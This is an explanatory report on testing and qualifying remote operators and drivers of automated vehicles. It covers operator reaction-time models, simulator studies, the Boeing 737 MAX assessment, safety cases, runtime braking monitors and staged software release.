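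### A variable operator for the shuttle

Suppose the town shuttle is travelling at 10 metres a second and its software fails to recognise a fallen branch 40 metres ahead. The remote operator sees the branch and has to press the stop button, after which the shuttle brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If T is the time from the branch's appearance until the brakes start to work, the shuttle stops in time when

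10T + 10² / (2 × 4) ≤ 40

Braking takes 12.5 metres, which leaves 27.5 metres, so T can be at most 2.75 seconds. An operator model with a fixed delay of 2 seconds stops the shuttle 7.5 metres short of the branch in every run.

Now suppose that T follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of a collision is

P(T > 2.75) = 1 − Φ(ln(2.75 / 2) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.637) ≈ 0.26

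where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. About 26 per cent of runs fail, although the typical operator hasn't changed. Using the mean as a fixed delay wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the mean is 2.27 seconds and still passes. In about 8 per cent of runs the operator takes more than 4 seconds, and the shuttle hits the branch at full speed.

The operator would have to see the branch from about 77 metres away to reduce failures to 1 per cent. Like other estimates of rare failures, the 77-metre figure depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the log standard deviation were 0.4, the failure rate would fall only from 26 to 21 per cent at 40 metres, but from 1 to about 0.2 per cent at 77 metres.

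The delay also depends on what else the operator is doing. If the median rises to 4 seconds while the operator handles another call, 77 per cent of runs fail. Storms bring down branches and also make shuttles call for help more often, so averaging the delay over quiet and busy hours would understate the risk, just as modelling an average pilot would.

### The human driver as a yardstick

Testers also use modelled people as a standard for an automated system to meet. They put a reference driver and the system into the same simulated conflict and compare the results. Unlike a comparison with crash records, this can leave out drunk and distracted drivers.

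In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving that set a standard of this kind in words. The January draft of the global text called for performance at least as good as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley notes that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance measure. Manufacturers and authorities can therefore disagree about how quickly such a driver reacts.

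An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, describes how a model driver responds when a car cuts in ahead. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The model helps to separate collisions that the system should prevent from those that a competent driver couldn't have prevented.

A standard based on human performance can be too lenient for a machine that reacts faster than people do. The regulation doesn't apply its driver model to pedestrians, but if it did, the modelled driver would hit the child who steps out 12 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, this driver would travel 9.6 metres before braking and need at least 4.6 metres more to stop. The shuttle with a delay of 0.3 seconds stops 3.7 metres short of the child. If a shuttle only had to match this driver, one with a delay of a full second could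 hit the child and still pass.

Waymo's reference driver model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly events depart from what a driver would expect, so it reacts faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts across gradually.

In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tested the reference driver on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They put the reference driver and Waymo's software in the position of the road user who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. The reference driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84 per cent with the reference driver and by 93 per cent with Waymo's software.

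The difference in crashes avoided is one in eight, or a few cases in a small sample from a single city. The sample included only crashes, not conflicts that human drivers handled well, so the study couldn't show whether the software would do worse in some of those. Waymo built the software, the reference driver and the simulation, so independent checks of the model's response times are especially valuable.

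A reference driver like this one also covers only the last few seconds before a possible collision. Careful drivers avoid many emergencies by slowing down earlier, for example beside a row of parked vans where a child might step out. A comparison that begins when the child steps out does not measure this earlier caution.

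## Testing and qualifying operators in simulators

A model of the shuttle's operator needs a typical reaction time and the spread around it, which can only come from real people. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, a person does the operator's job in real time while a computer simulates the vehicle and its surroundings. Organisations also use simulators to train operators and to decide who is fit for the job.

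### Setting up the test

Suppose the town wants to know whether a remote operator will notice that a shuttle is about to drive into a flooded underpass. The testers should recruit people like those who will do the job, such as control-room staff of various ages and levels of experience. The engineers who designed the console are easier to recruit, but they know what every symbol means and probably which faults to expect.

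Participants then need training, or the test will mostly measure how fast they learn the console. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues gave 12 helicopter pilots an hour of teaching and four practice sessions of about 20 minutes, and let each practise until comfortable.

Participants shouldn't know when a fault will occur, or whether there will be one. One operator might handle routine calls for 70 minutes before a shuttle approaches the underpass, while another has a session with no faults.

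Testers should also introduce the fault at its source. To simulate mud on a camera hiding the water, for example, they should alter the camera images and let the software produce whatever warnings and odd behaviour follow. Making the simulated shuttle drive into the water on cue is simpler, but leaves out much of what the operator would see and hear.

Testers can use a hazard analysis to choose which faults to try. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that used STPA before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Among other problems, the team found that some handovers between human and software were ambiguous. The analysis uncovered 50 additional safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

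### What testers measure

Measuring response time requires deciding when the clock starts. In the underpass test, it could start when the water becomes visible, when the shuttle should have begun to brake, or when a warning sounds. A fast response can also reflect poor judgment, since an operator who stops the shuttle at every puddle will score very well at the underpass. Testers therefore also record whether the action was right and how close the shuttle came to harm.

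Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures it by freezing the simulation and asking participants questions with known answers, such as which shuttles are stationary. This checks their knowledge directly, but freezing disrupts the task, and participants can learn from the questions what to watch. SAGAT also doesn't suit trials that last only a few seconds.

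The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids interruptions by asking participants to rate ten items afterwards. The score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 students and research staff watched a simulated car or drone drive or fly itself until up to three other vehicles converged on it. Each participant did 18 trials, some with camera views, some with a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was, and some with both. The researchers used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which includes ratings of supply, the attention the person had available, and demand, the attention the situation required.

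With camera views alone, the average score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Most of the difference reflects how hard the task felt. Ratings on the three demand items were an average of 1.86 points higher each for the drone, which lowers the score by 5.6 points, slightly more than the whole difference. Lower understanding and higher supply almost cancelled each other out. A participant who saw every drone but found the task demanding could therefore score worse than one who missed a car but felt relaxed.

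Participants also rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off, than with the screens alone. This result is harder to interpret because the study's outcome measures were questionnaire scores, not whether participants correctly reported how many vehicles had approached and from where. The vest may be better at showing directions, but Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SAGAT reflected what people knew, while SART was closer to how confident they felt.

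Workload usually comes from another questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the weighted version, they also compare the six in pairs, and the number of times they pick each one becomes its weight:

workload = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / 15

Here rᵢ is a rating, wᵢ is its weight, and 15 is the number of pairs. In the experiment with cars and drones, the correlation between workload and SART's demand score was between 0.55 and 0.90, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. A single workload score can hide a dangerous peak. If an operator's workload is 2 out of 10 for 55 minutes and 10 for the other five, the average for the hour is only 2.7.

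Trust questionnaires measure how strongly people agree with statements about the automation. A high score isn't necessarily good, because the right amount of trust depends on how reliable the automation is. Testers can learn more by having the automation give both good and bad suggestions and recording which ones the operator accepts. An operator who accepts 95 of 100 good suggestions and 8 of 10 bad ones trusts the automation too much, regardless of their questionnaire score.

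### Drivers and robot supervisors

An automated car can warn its driver to take over. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator experiment on these warnings, led by Camila Correa-Julian of UCLA, with 72 participants. The probability of a collision was 6 per cent with a timely warning and up to 52 per cent without one. Heavy traffic increased drivers' mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning.

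But a system that fails to detect a motorcycle can't warn anyone about it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment on such silent failures. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In each of eight automated drives, it steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would hit it unless the driver intervened.

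In half of these drives, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could feel the other's force through the wheel. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted sooner and kept a longer time to collision when they shared the steering. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In shared steering, they counted a response as starting when the two forces opposed each other, which a passive hand on the wheel might cause. The difference in time to collision doesn't have this problem, but it was smaller.

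Drivers' ratings of their own control were a poor guide to how they performed. Drivers who reacted faster felt less in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, which was that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the automation pulled in opposite directions. A tester who relied on the ratings could easily choose the wrong steering system.

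An operator's experience affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Participants could help the robot once in each tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

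Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself, and the robot explored more after their help. The area it covered after novices helped was not significantly different from the area it covered alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and far above the middle group (4.2), although only 19 people answered that question. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Some interventions make things worse, which complicates the usual assumption that an operator is a safeguard.

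Operators who supervise several vehicles must also decide which one needs help. Fifteen employees of the Swedish truck maker Scania, most of whom worked in research and development, each supervised ten simulated lorries after about 15 minutes of training. The lorries asked for help with problems such as a deep puddle and a bathtub on the road. Switching between supervising the fleet and driving one lorry remotely was easier than the researchers expected, but several participants missed incoming alarms. A delay at road works was harder to diagnose because it triggered no alarm. A test with people who help to design such systems may well underestimate these difficulties.

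### NASA's test of ACAS Xu

*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of how well drone pilots could follow the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Sixteen active-duty military drone pilots each flew four trials of about 45 minutes while answering chat messages and dealing with scripted equipment faults. Retired air traffic controllers handled the simulated airspace, and a sensor model added realistic errors.

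An earlier trial had shown that the pilots couldn't respond as fast as the standard pilot model, which allows 5 seconds for a first advisory and 2.5 for later ones. They took an average of 4.5 seconds for advisories to climb or descend, 7.4 for turns, and 9.1 for advisories that combined the two. The researchers therefore changed the console so that it entered the advised heading or vertical speed automatically, and the pilot only had to click "Send".

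In the main test, pilots responded to first advisories in 2.9 seconds on average. They met the 5-second limit for first advisories 97 per cent of the time and the 2.5-second limit for later advisories 70 per cent of the time. Because a small change to the console had a large effect, response times measured on one console are weak evidence of response times on another.

The pilots followed 94 per cent of advisories to climb or descend, but only 51 per cent of updated headings. Most of the missed headings are less alarming than they seem, because the system typically gave four or five during one encounter, and pilots were often still turning in the right direction when the next arrived. The pilots found the updates excessive.

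The test also exposed a fault in the display. ACAS Xu calculated which vertical speeds were safe, and the console converted these into safe altitudes with an overly simple formula, so the display sometimes showed an unsafe climb or descent as safe. In nine cases, a pilot had time to avoid an aircraft that was broadcasting its position but still came too close to it. The display fault caused six of these. A simulation that passed ACAS Xu's output straight to a modelled pilot would have missed the fault.

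### What a small sample can show

Most of these experiments had between 12 and 27 participants. Suppose 20 operators face the flooded underpass and all of them stop the shuttle. The true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate all 20 would stop the shuttle about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering this upper limit to 1 per cent would take 299 operators without an error.

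Giving each person more trials doesn't fully solve this problem. The 12 helicopter pilots flew about 360 encounters in total without a near mid-air collision. If the encounters were independent, the upper limit on the rate of near mid-air collisions would be 0.8 per cent per encounter. But if some pilots are prone to the error and others never make it, the sample size is 12, and up to 22 per cent of pilots could be prone to it. The analysis by Jiang and colleagues appears to treat 108 runs by 27 people as independent, which makes the differences between novices and experts look more certain than they are.

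Small tests are still useful for some purposes. If a confusing symbol misleads one operator in five, a test with ten participants has an 89 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Twenty participants can also give a useful average response time. But comparing the error rates of two consoles takes many more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent, testers need about 435 participants for each console.

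### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the best-known failure of this kind of testing, the simulated fault was incomplete, so a larger sample wouldn't have helped. The system was an automatic function on a crewed airliner, but the same mistake is possible with any machine that relies on a person to correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains what happened.

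The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

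To test what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator as far and as fast as MCAS could, and pilots assessed the effect. They could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column get heavier. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, trim against it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Its assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

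The simulator tests did not reproduce the cause of the activation. On the accident flights, one sensor gave a false high reading. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The crews therefore faced several alarms at once, most of which suggested other problems.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In the last six minutes, MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but only partly near the end.

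A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same false reading. After several of these nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain turned off the trim with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he turned it off again for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

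On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false reading and telling pilots to leave the trim switched off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. The captain only partly countered MCAS's first nose-down movement. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS then moved the trim nose-down once more, causing the nose to drop.

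Three crews each responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. It recommended that the FAA develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots and require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany such a fault. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

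A full simulation of the aircraft with a false sensor reading would have produced the missing alerts, but it might still not have revealed the danger if the participants were expert pilots who knew the test was about the stabiliser. Ordinary airline crews expecting a routine departure would have given much better evidence. Repeating the original test wasn't enough either. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and the hazard's classification didn't change.

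### Do people behave the same way in simulators?

Participants in a test usually expect something to go wrong. George and colleagues warned their drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and every automated drive included a failure. The helicopter pilots met another aircraft about every five minutes. Suppose a shuttle operator has to intervene urgently once in 200 hours of work. In a two-hour test with six emergencies, urgent interventions are 600 times as frequent, and the participant is no longer surprised after the first one. Twenty participants therefore provide only 20 observations of how people respond to a surprise, however long the test lasts.

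Boredom is hard to reproduce in a short session. The Scania participants expected the job to become boring, but they did it for only about an hour and a half and talked to the researchers throughout. The town could make the test more realistic by presenting the flooded underpass in the sixth hour of an ordinary shift. Few researchers do this, probably because it takes far more time per participant.

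People in simulators also know that nobody can get hurt, which could make them careless, or calmer than they would be in a real emergency. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that methods for testing human-machine teams rely on people responding predictably, which they may not do under stress.

Some evidence suggests that tests overstate compliance. In NASA's tests, drone pilots followed 94 per cent of advisories to climb or descend, whereas Londner and Moss found in radar records that airline pilots responded to only 56 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the pilots and systems differed and many of the recorded encounters were safe. Still, safety modellers should check the 94 per cent figure against real flights before using it.

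Researchers often ask participants how realistic a simulator is. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings from a Dutch test of automatic train operation with 26 working railway staff. On a scale from 1 to 5, traffic controllers rated the simulator 3.9, network controllers 3.4 and train drivers 3.1. These opinions don't show whether staff would make the same decisions at work. Technical limits also kept the researchers from simulating any incidents. Staff ran each scenario first without automation and then with it, and said the second run was easier because they already knew what would happen. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of automation from the effect of practice.

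A simulator can give inaccurate response times and still show correctly which of two consoles is better. Psychologists say such a simulator has relative validity but lacks absolute validity, which would require the response times themselves to be accurate. Relative validity is easier to achieve, but it can fail too. For example, a quiet chime and a loud alarm might work equally well on a participant who expects trouble, but very differently on someone who has been watching an uneventful screen for hours.

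Remote operators are in one way easier to test than drivers or pilots, because their real job also takes place in front of screens. The town can compare how long the same people take to answer routine calls in the simulator and at work. If the times differ, it should distrust the simulator's results for emergencies too. It could also mix recorded requests with known answers into quiet parts of a real shift, which would be a good way to find assistants who give wrong answers about school buses, as long as the recordings never delay a real call.

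### Training and certifying operators

Simulators let operators practise handling faults that would be too dangerous or too rare to practise on a real vehicle. A sensible course begins with normal operation and single faults, then adds combinations, such as a lost data link while two other shuttles are waiting. The examination should use scenarios the trainee hasn't seen. The examiner needs a pass mark set beforehand, and some errors, such as sending a shuttle past a stopped school bus, should mean an automatic fail.

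Confidence is a poor reason to end training, as the robot supervisors showed. Nor does a good score in the simulator prove that the skill transfers to real work. To measure transfer, trainers can compare a group that practises in a simulator first with a group that learns only on the real system:

transfer ratio = (R₀ − R₁) / S

The transfer effectiveness ratio, (R₀ − R₁)/S, measures how much practice on the real system each simulator hour saves. R₀ is the time operators trained without the simulator need on the real system to reach the required standard, R₁ is the time the simulator group still needs there, and S is the time that group spent in the simulator. If operators need 20 hours without the simulator, or 12 after ten hours in it, the ratio is 0.8, so each simulator hour saves an average of 48 minutes of real practice. But researchers cannot stage real floods and collisions for this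 comparison, so direct evidence of transfer is weakest for the emergencies that matter most.

The experiments described here lasted a few hours or a day, so they did not test whether operators remember the right response months later. There is reason to expect some decay, since Dressler and colleagues list loss of skill and slower reactions among the risks for train drivers who mostly monitor automation. The town could measure the decay by giving operators an unannounced emergency in the simulator one, three and six months after training, then use the results to decide how often to hold refresher courses.

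A software update can make some of this training outdated. Suppose the shuttle used to stop whenever it called for help, but a new version keeps moving slowly while it waits. An operator who learned on the old version may think there is plenty of time to respond. The town should therefore retest operators after any change to what they see, what the controls do, or how long they have to act, but it need not retest them after a change to the format of stored logs.

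NASA's work on ACAS Xu shows how easily testing can leave out the people who will use a system. A later version of the software updated its headings less often, as the pilots had wanted. The team checked it in what they called a "quick-and-dirty look", with a researcher at the controls who waited about 3 seconds before following each of 12 advisories. This confirmed that updates had become less frequent, but it couldn't show whether pilots would now follow them more often.

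### Current rules for remote operators

California distinguishes between people who drive a vehicle remotely and people who only assist it. Rules adopted in April 2026 set licensing qualifications for remote staff, and permit and training requirements for both roles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Including assistants makes sense because giving a vehicle incorrect guidance can be as dangerous as a steering error.

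The rules for ships are less settled. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code has applied to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more since 1 July but isn't mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) explains. Remote crew should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions and override it if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. The ship's master keeps overall responsibility, even from ashore. However, the master should be on board if anyone else is, according to The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*.

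The code doesn't yet create a separate qualification for this work. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that national authorities "may" consider the existing international training and watchkeeping standards for staff in remote operations centres. Those standards, which date from a 1978 convention for seafarers, are a reasonable start for collision rules and navigation, but a certificate for keeping watch on one ship's bridge is weak evidence that somebody can supervise several ships through screens. gCaptain, a shipping news site, notes that the industry still has to develop competency standards and routes to certification. The IMO expects a mandatory code to take effect on 1 January 2032.

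## From test evidence to approval and monitored use

Even with a tested shuttle and a qualified operator, the town still has to decide whether the service may open, which requires weighing results from simulators, closed roads and trial runs together. Developers increasingly do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before driverless vehicles did.

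### One branch of a safety case

The top-level claim in the shuttle's safety case is that the service is acceptably safe on its route. Nobody can test that directly, so the team splits it into narrower claims about pedestrians, other traffic, fire, hacking and the remote operator. The first claim about pedestrians might be that when one steps out and the shuttle has room to stop, it fails to stop in at most 1 of every 1,000 cases. This claim would apply in daylight, on dry or wet asphalt and at up to 30 km/h.

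The argument explains why the evidence should be convincing. The team might reason that such a failure must begin in one of three ways: the network misses the pedestrian, the software and brakes respond too late, or the shuttle leaves its permitted conditions without detecting it. If these happen at most 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 times per 1,000 encounters, the total can't exceed one per 1,000 encounters. This limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together, because overlap only lowers the total. But it assumes that the list is complete, which tests of the three parts can't check, so the team also tests the whole shuttle.

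| Evidence | Failures | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Remaining doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Simulation | 4 in 10,000 encounters | 0.09% | Real brakes may grip less |
| Closed road | 0 in 300 | 1% | Dummies never turn back |
| Trial service with an attendant aboard | 0 in 600 | 0.5% | The attendant braked first in 15 more |

Only the simulation is extensive enough to support a claim of a 0.1 per cent failure rate. Pooling the 900 clean encounters from the road and the trial gives an upper limit of 0.33 per cent, more than three times that rate. In this argument, those encounters are mainly evidence that the simulator can be trusted. If the shuttle would have failed each of the 15 times the attendant intervened, its failure rate in the trial was 2.4 per cent, so the team has to reconstruct each intervention before excluding it.

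A useful safety case records what the team will do about each doubt. The team can run another test, restrict the service, add a safeguard or ask the authority to accept the risk. For example, the claim doesn't mention wet leaves, so the team might keep the shuttle off leafy streets in October until somebody has tested it there.

Even if the claim is true, the claimed failure rate has to be low enough. If pedestrians step out on one trip in 100 and the town runs 1,000 trips a day, there will be about 10 encounters a day. At one failure per 1,000 encounters, that is one failure every 100 days on average. The town would be right to refuse approval unless something else catches most of the failures.

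### When several sources share an error

Agreement among three sources of evidence is less convincing when their errors share a cause. Suppose each source has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, all three will be misleading in only 1 case in 1,000. But if half of each source's 10 per cent comes from one shared cause, such as a simulator that overestimates grip on wet roads, the chance that all three are misleading rises to just over 5 per cent, about fifty times as high.

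Track tests and trial runs can share a simulator's errors even though they use a real vehicle. If the team used the simulator to choose the track tests, the crew may never test the conditions that the simulator gets wrong. The team may also have used it to produce training images for the network, give the operators practice, and choose "safe" streets for the trial. A wrong assumption about grip could then have affected all the results, even though each looks like separate support for the claim.

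The 737 MAX had a simpler version of this problem, since both of Boeing's simulator assessments of MCAS left out the same alarms.

Teams can look for shared errors by listing the tools, data, people and assumptions behind each piece of evidence, then removing one item and checking how much of the argument still holds. Without its simulator, the shuttle's team could claim a failure rate of 0.33 per cent at best, and even that figure depends on the 15 interventions. The team could make its track tests less dependent on the simulator by letting an outside crew choose some of them without seeing the simulator's results.

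Keeping evidence separate takes extra work, because each group has to build and check its own simulator. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon instead give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This is sensible for most tests, since checking one simulator thoroughly is easier than checking ten. But if the contractor and the government use the same enemy model, the government's test can't reveal what that model leaves out.

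### The objection about confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, has raised this objection to safety cases since 2011. Leveson argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because that is how they will find hazards.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case, completed the year before the fire, was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Consumer Reports (2026),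 the American consumer organisation, warns that without independent evaluation a safety case for a driverless car could similarly become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether its vehicle is safe enough.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and change the method. One group of researchers says a team earns confidence by removing reasons for doubt. The team lists the ways its claim could be false, such as "the dummies are easier to detect than people", and may count only the doubts that evidence has eliminated. It can also state before a test which result would make it withdraw the claim, which makes a bad result harder to explain away, though the team can still miss an important doubt.

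Another reply is to give the safety case to an independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws in it. That helps only if the reviewer does the work. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who, according to Haddon-Cave, signed it off without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

Groups disagree about who counts as an independent reviewer. Consumer Reports wants the government or outside experts to check the claims. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wants to allow reviewers from inside the company if they are separate enough from the developers, because outsiders would need access to trade secrets and there may be too few of them. It also fears that American courts will treat a company's written safety analyses as admissions, and asks for legal protection.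 The request is self-interested, but the problem is real, because a company will record fewer doubts about safety if it expects them to be used against it in court.

Few controlled experiments compare these remedies. Bias can also affect fixed tests, since people choose them and decide what counts as a pass. The objection seems strongest against a safety case that a company writes after finishing the vehicle, when acting on a serious doubt would be expensive.

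### Runtime monitors

No safety case covers everything the shuttle will meet, so its designers can add a runtime monitor, which is simpler than the driving software and checked separately. It tracks the system in use and triggers a safe fallback. The driving software controls the shuttle until the monitor calculates that waiting any longer would make a safe stop impossible.

For the shuttle, the monitor might use its own radar to measure the distance d to the nearest solid object ahead. It doesn't need to know whether the object is a child or a post. It takes over and brakes when

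d ≤ vτ + v²/(2a) + m

In this formula, v is the shuttle's speed, τ is the longest delay before the brakes work (including the wait for the monitor's next check), a is the assumed braking deceleration, and m is a margin. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of one metre, the monitor takes over when an obstacle is 9.3 metres away. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead and the driving software does nothing, the monitor acts about a third of a second later, and the shuttle stops a metre from the child. If the driving software brakes within 0.3 seconds, the monitor never intervenes.

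A rule this short is much easier to verify than a neural network. Engineers can prove that it works, provided that the radar is right and the brakes perform as assumed. Most of its failures come from those two conditions or from what happens after the switch:

- On wet leaves the brakes might manage only 3 metres per second squared. The monitor still waits until 9.3 metres, and the shuttle hits the child at about 19 km/h. If it always assumed the weaker braking, it would take over at 15 metres and interrupt many stops that the driving software had under control.
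- The radar may miss the child or report a drain cover as an obstacle. A false alarm makes the shuttle brake hard in front of the car behind.
- Stopping isn't always safe. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing needs a different fallback, and an aircraft can't stop at all.
- If the monitor returns control as soon as the gap opens, the driving software may accelerate towards the same object again. Designers can require a full stop and the operator's permission first.
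- The monitor itself can crash. The brakes should therefore come on if its regular "still working" signal stops.

Suppose that without the monitor, the shuttle would fail to stop once every 100 days, and that the monitor misses one in 100 of those cases. The shuttle would hit somebody about once in 27 years. But if mud or spray blinds both systems and the monitor misses half the cases, the interval is only 200 days. Testers therefore need to measure how often the monitor works when the driving software has already failed, which they can't infer from its success rate in ordinary traffic.

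Volvo's built-in emergency braking could have served as a monitor in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, Uber's system disabled it while Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

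### Staged release and incident reports

Developers can also limit the harm from an unknown fault by releasing a system gradually. Suppose a new version of the shuttle's software has a fault that endangers somebody on one trip in 500, and staff take a week to notice and react. With 1,000 trips a day, using the new version on every trip would lead to about 14 dangerous events in that week, while using it on 5 per cent of trips would lead to 0.7 on average.

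The small release also has an even chance of producing no dangerous event that week. If the town takes the quiet week as proof of safety, it only postpones the problem. Keeping the release small for three weeks raises the chance of seeing the fault to 88 per cent. Each stage should therefore last until it has included enough relevant trips, rather than for a fixed number of weeks. Waymo's monitoring did not record its first school-bus failure until about a week after most of the fleet had received the faulty version.

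Early stages usually restrict operating conditions as well, for example to daylight, dry roads and speeds up to 20 km/h, with an attendant aboard. This reduces risk, but adding winter service later should mean reassessing the part of the safety case that relies on those restrictions.

An incident report is most useful if engineers can turn it into tests. They reproduce the event in a simulator, vary the speeds, positions and weather to find how far the problem extends, fix it, and rerun all the tests on every later version. They should also find out which claim in the safety case was false. A missed school bus, for example, might disprove a claim about the network, the prediction software or the remote assistant, and each would need different tests.

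A crash report alone doesn't contain enough information for this. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the vehicle had asked for a takeover or begun a safe stop, and whether a remote person was involved. Information about remote involvement would have been essential in the case of the assistant who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report miles driven.

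The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that crash-reporting thresholds can capture minor incidents. A threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and a car may need towing after a trivial bump because a sensor is damaged. These are fair objections to using the counts as a measure of danger, but weaker ones to collecting the reports, because a trivial bump can reveal the same fault as a fatal crash. In the United States, NHTSA has moved towards lighter reporting, and in 2026 it sought approval for streamlined crash-reporting requirements that concentrate on safety-critical information.

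### The UN rules for road vehicles

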